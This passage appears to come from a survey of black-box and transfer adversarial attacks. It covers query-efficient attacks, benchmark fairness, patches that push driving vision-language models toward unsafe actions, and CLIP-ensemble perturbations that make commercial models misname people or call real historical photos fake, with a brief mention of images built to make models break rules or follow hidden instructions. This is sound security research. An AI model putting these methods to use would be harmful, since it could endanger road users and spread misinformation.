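A source model's gradient can also give HopSkipJump a direction to follow. On a 224×224 image, HopSkipJump's own gradient estimate has an expected cosine of only 0.02 with the victim's gradient after 100 queries. A source gradient with a cosine of 0.1 is five times as well aligned and requires no queries to the victim. Reaching 0.1 from labels alone would take about 2,400 queries on this image but only about 50 on a 32×32 one, so the source is most useful on large images.

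More queries gradually cancel the random error in HopSkipJump's gradient estimate, but recomputing the source model's gradient doesn't reduce its error as an estimate of the victim's. It therefore makes sense to use the source model to choose which directions to test and the victim's labels to decide which to keep. Some hybrid attacks do this by drawing their random directions from a smaller set chosen using the source model.

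In the RobustBlack experiments, combining queries with ordinary source models was not always better than using either alone. TREMBA trains a generator on several source models, then uses queries to search among the perturbations it can produce. It succeeded on 89.6% of images against the undefended ResNet-50, about the same as LGV, which uses no queries. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 it succeeded on only 3.6%, while Square Attack, which uses no source model, succeeded on 16.1%. A poor source can evidently limit the search to perturbations that don't work on the victim.

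### What makes black-box comparisons unfair

Suya and colleagues found that researchers often compare a new attack with older ones that had less information. For example, a new attack may use source models while the baseline uses only queries, although the baseline could use source models too. When Suya and colleagues gave one such baseline the same source models, the newer attack no longer performed better.

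Suya and colleagues also found that more information doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Some services return the probabilities of only the few most likely classes. They adapted existing attacks to this case and improved on the best previous results, but the attacks still did worse than label-only ones. An attacker can always ignore the probabilities and use the top label, so the lower success rate must come from the methods.

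Researchers usually give every transfer attack the same number of steps. But an attacker is more likely to have limited time, and a simple attack can take many more steps in that time than one that computes 20 gradients per step. When Suya and colleagues compared attacks by running time, some ran for longer and achieved higher success rates. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues also fixes the number of steps, so the same objection applies to it.

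An average success rate also doesn't show how much results vary between images and tasks. Suya and colleagues recommend testing attacks in harder settings and finding better ways to choose which of several candidate examples to send to the victim model. This choice matters most when the attacker has only one attempt, because the example that fools the source model most convincingly may not be the most likely to transfer.

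### Patches against driving models

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and respond in text. Researchers have begun to use them in driving systems, where they describe the scene and recommend an action. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2025) tests how adversarial attacks transfer between three of these systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in a driving simulator.

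They made printed-style patches for a bus shelter near a crosswalk and a billboard beside a highway. The attack used only the source system's answers to about 6,000 queries per patch, so it can produce transferable examples without the source's gradients. A frame counted as a success if the system recommended the unsafe action the patch was meant to cause. The table gives the success rates at the crosswalk, in per cent.

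| Patch made on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

Fernandez and colleagues measure relative transfer by dividing a patch's success rate on another model by its success rate on its source model. They report means of 0.815 at the crosswalk and 0.833 on the highway, but one entry in each average doesn't follow their formula. LeapVAD's crosswalk patch succeeded on 72.1% of frames on OmniDrive and 71.7% on LeapVAD, so its ratio should be 1.01. They list 0.85, which matches dividing instead by 84.4%, the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch on OmniDrive. Correcting both entries raises the means to about 0.84 and 0.85.

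Fernandez and colleagues argue that patches transfer better between Dolphins and LeapVAD because they share CLIP-based image encoders, and that OmniDrive's different encoder partly isolates it. The correction hardly changes the averages, but it weakens this explanation, because corrected relative transfer at the crosswalk averages 0.91 between OmniDrive and LeapVAD and 0.86 between Dolphins and LeapVAD. The differences are also small for an experiment with five runs per pair, and the 8 to 12 frames in each run add little independent evidence because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene.

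The success rates are high enough to matter, but they don't show how much of the effect is specific to the optimised patterns. An ordinary advertisement or a patch of random colours in the same place would be a useful control. All the tests were simulated, so they also don't show how well a printed patch would work under real lighting and with a real camera.

### Commercial vision-language models

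Several commercial systems have proved vulnerable to examples made without any access to them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of public CLIP models, which represent images and text as comparable lists of numbers. The attack uses ordinary PGD, with random changes to the input, to make an image's representation resemble that of a different image or phrase. It therefore combines three of the ideas above, namely altered inputs, a loss on features and several source models.

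Zhang and colleagues took photographs of ten public figures and perturbed each one towards each of the other nine. They then asked four models who was in each of the 90 resulting images.

| Model | Named the intended wrong person | Did not name the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

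The first column is better evidence of transfer because a model would rarely name the intended person by accident, while the second column includes any photographs that the model would have failed to recognise anyway. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse to identify people, so the experiment did not include them. Success also varied with how similar the two people were, for example in gender and race.

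In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues perturbed eight photographs of well-documented historical events towards the phrase "fake news" and asked six models whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of trials, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 47.5%, GPT 5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick each in 67.5%, Grok 4.2 in 97.5% and a Gemini image model in 100%. Qwen's rate was below half, like Claude's, although Zhang and colleagues write that every model except Claude was fooled in most cases. With only eight photographs, small differences between models mean little.

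These attacks often failed when the image contained text. In screenshots of news articles, perturbing only the photograph didn't fool any of the tested models. Perturbing the whole screenshot fooled some, but not when the prompt asked what the article said about the person. Attacks on pictures of medicine boxes needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one, and even then the models often mentioned the real text. The perturbations were also sometimes visible, especially in high-resolution images.

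How well an attack transfers depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which images designed to make a model break its rules or follow hidden instructions transferred unreliably. Perturbations that make a model misidentify an object or person transferred more consistently. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to low-level visual representations that many models share, whereas the response to an instruction depends more on how each model was trained to behave.
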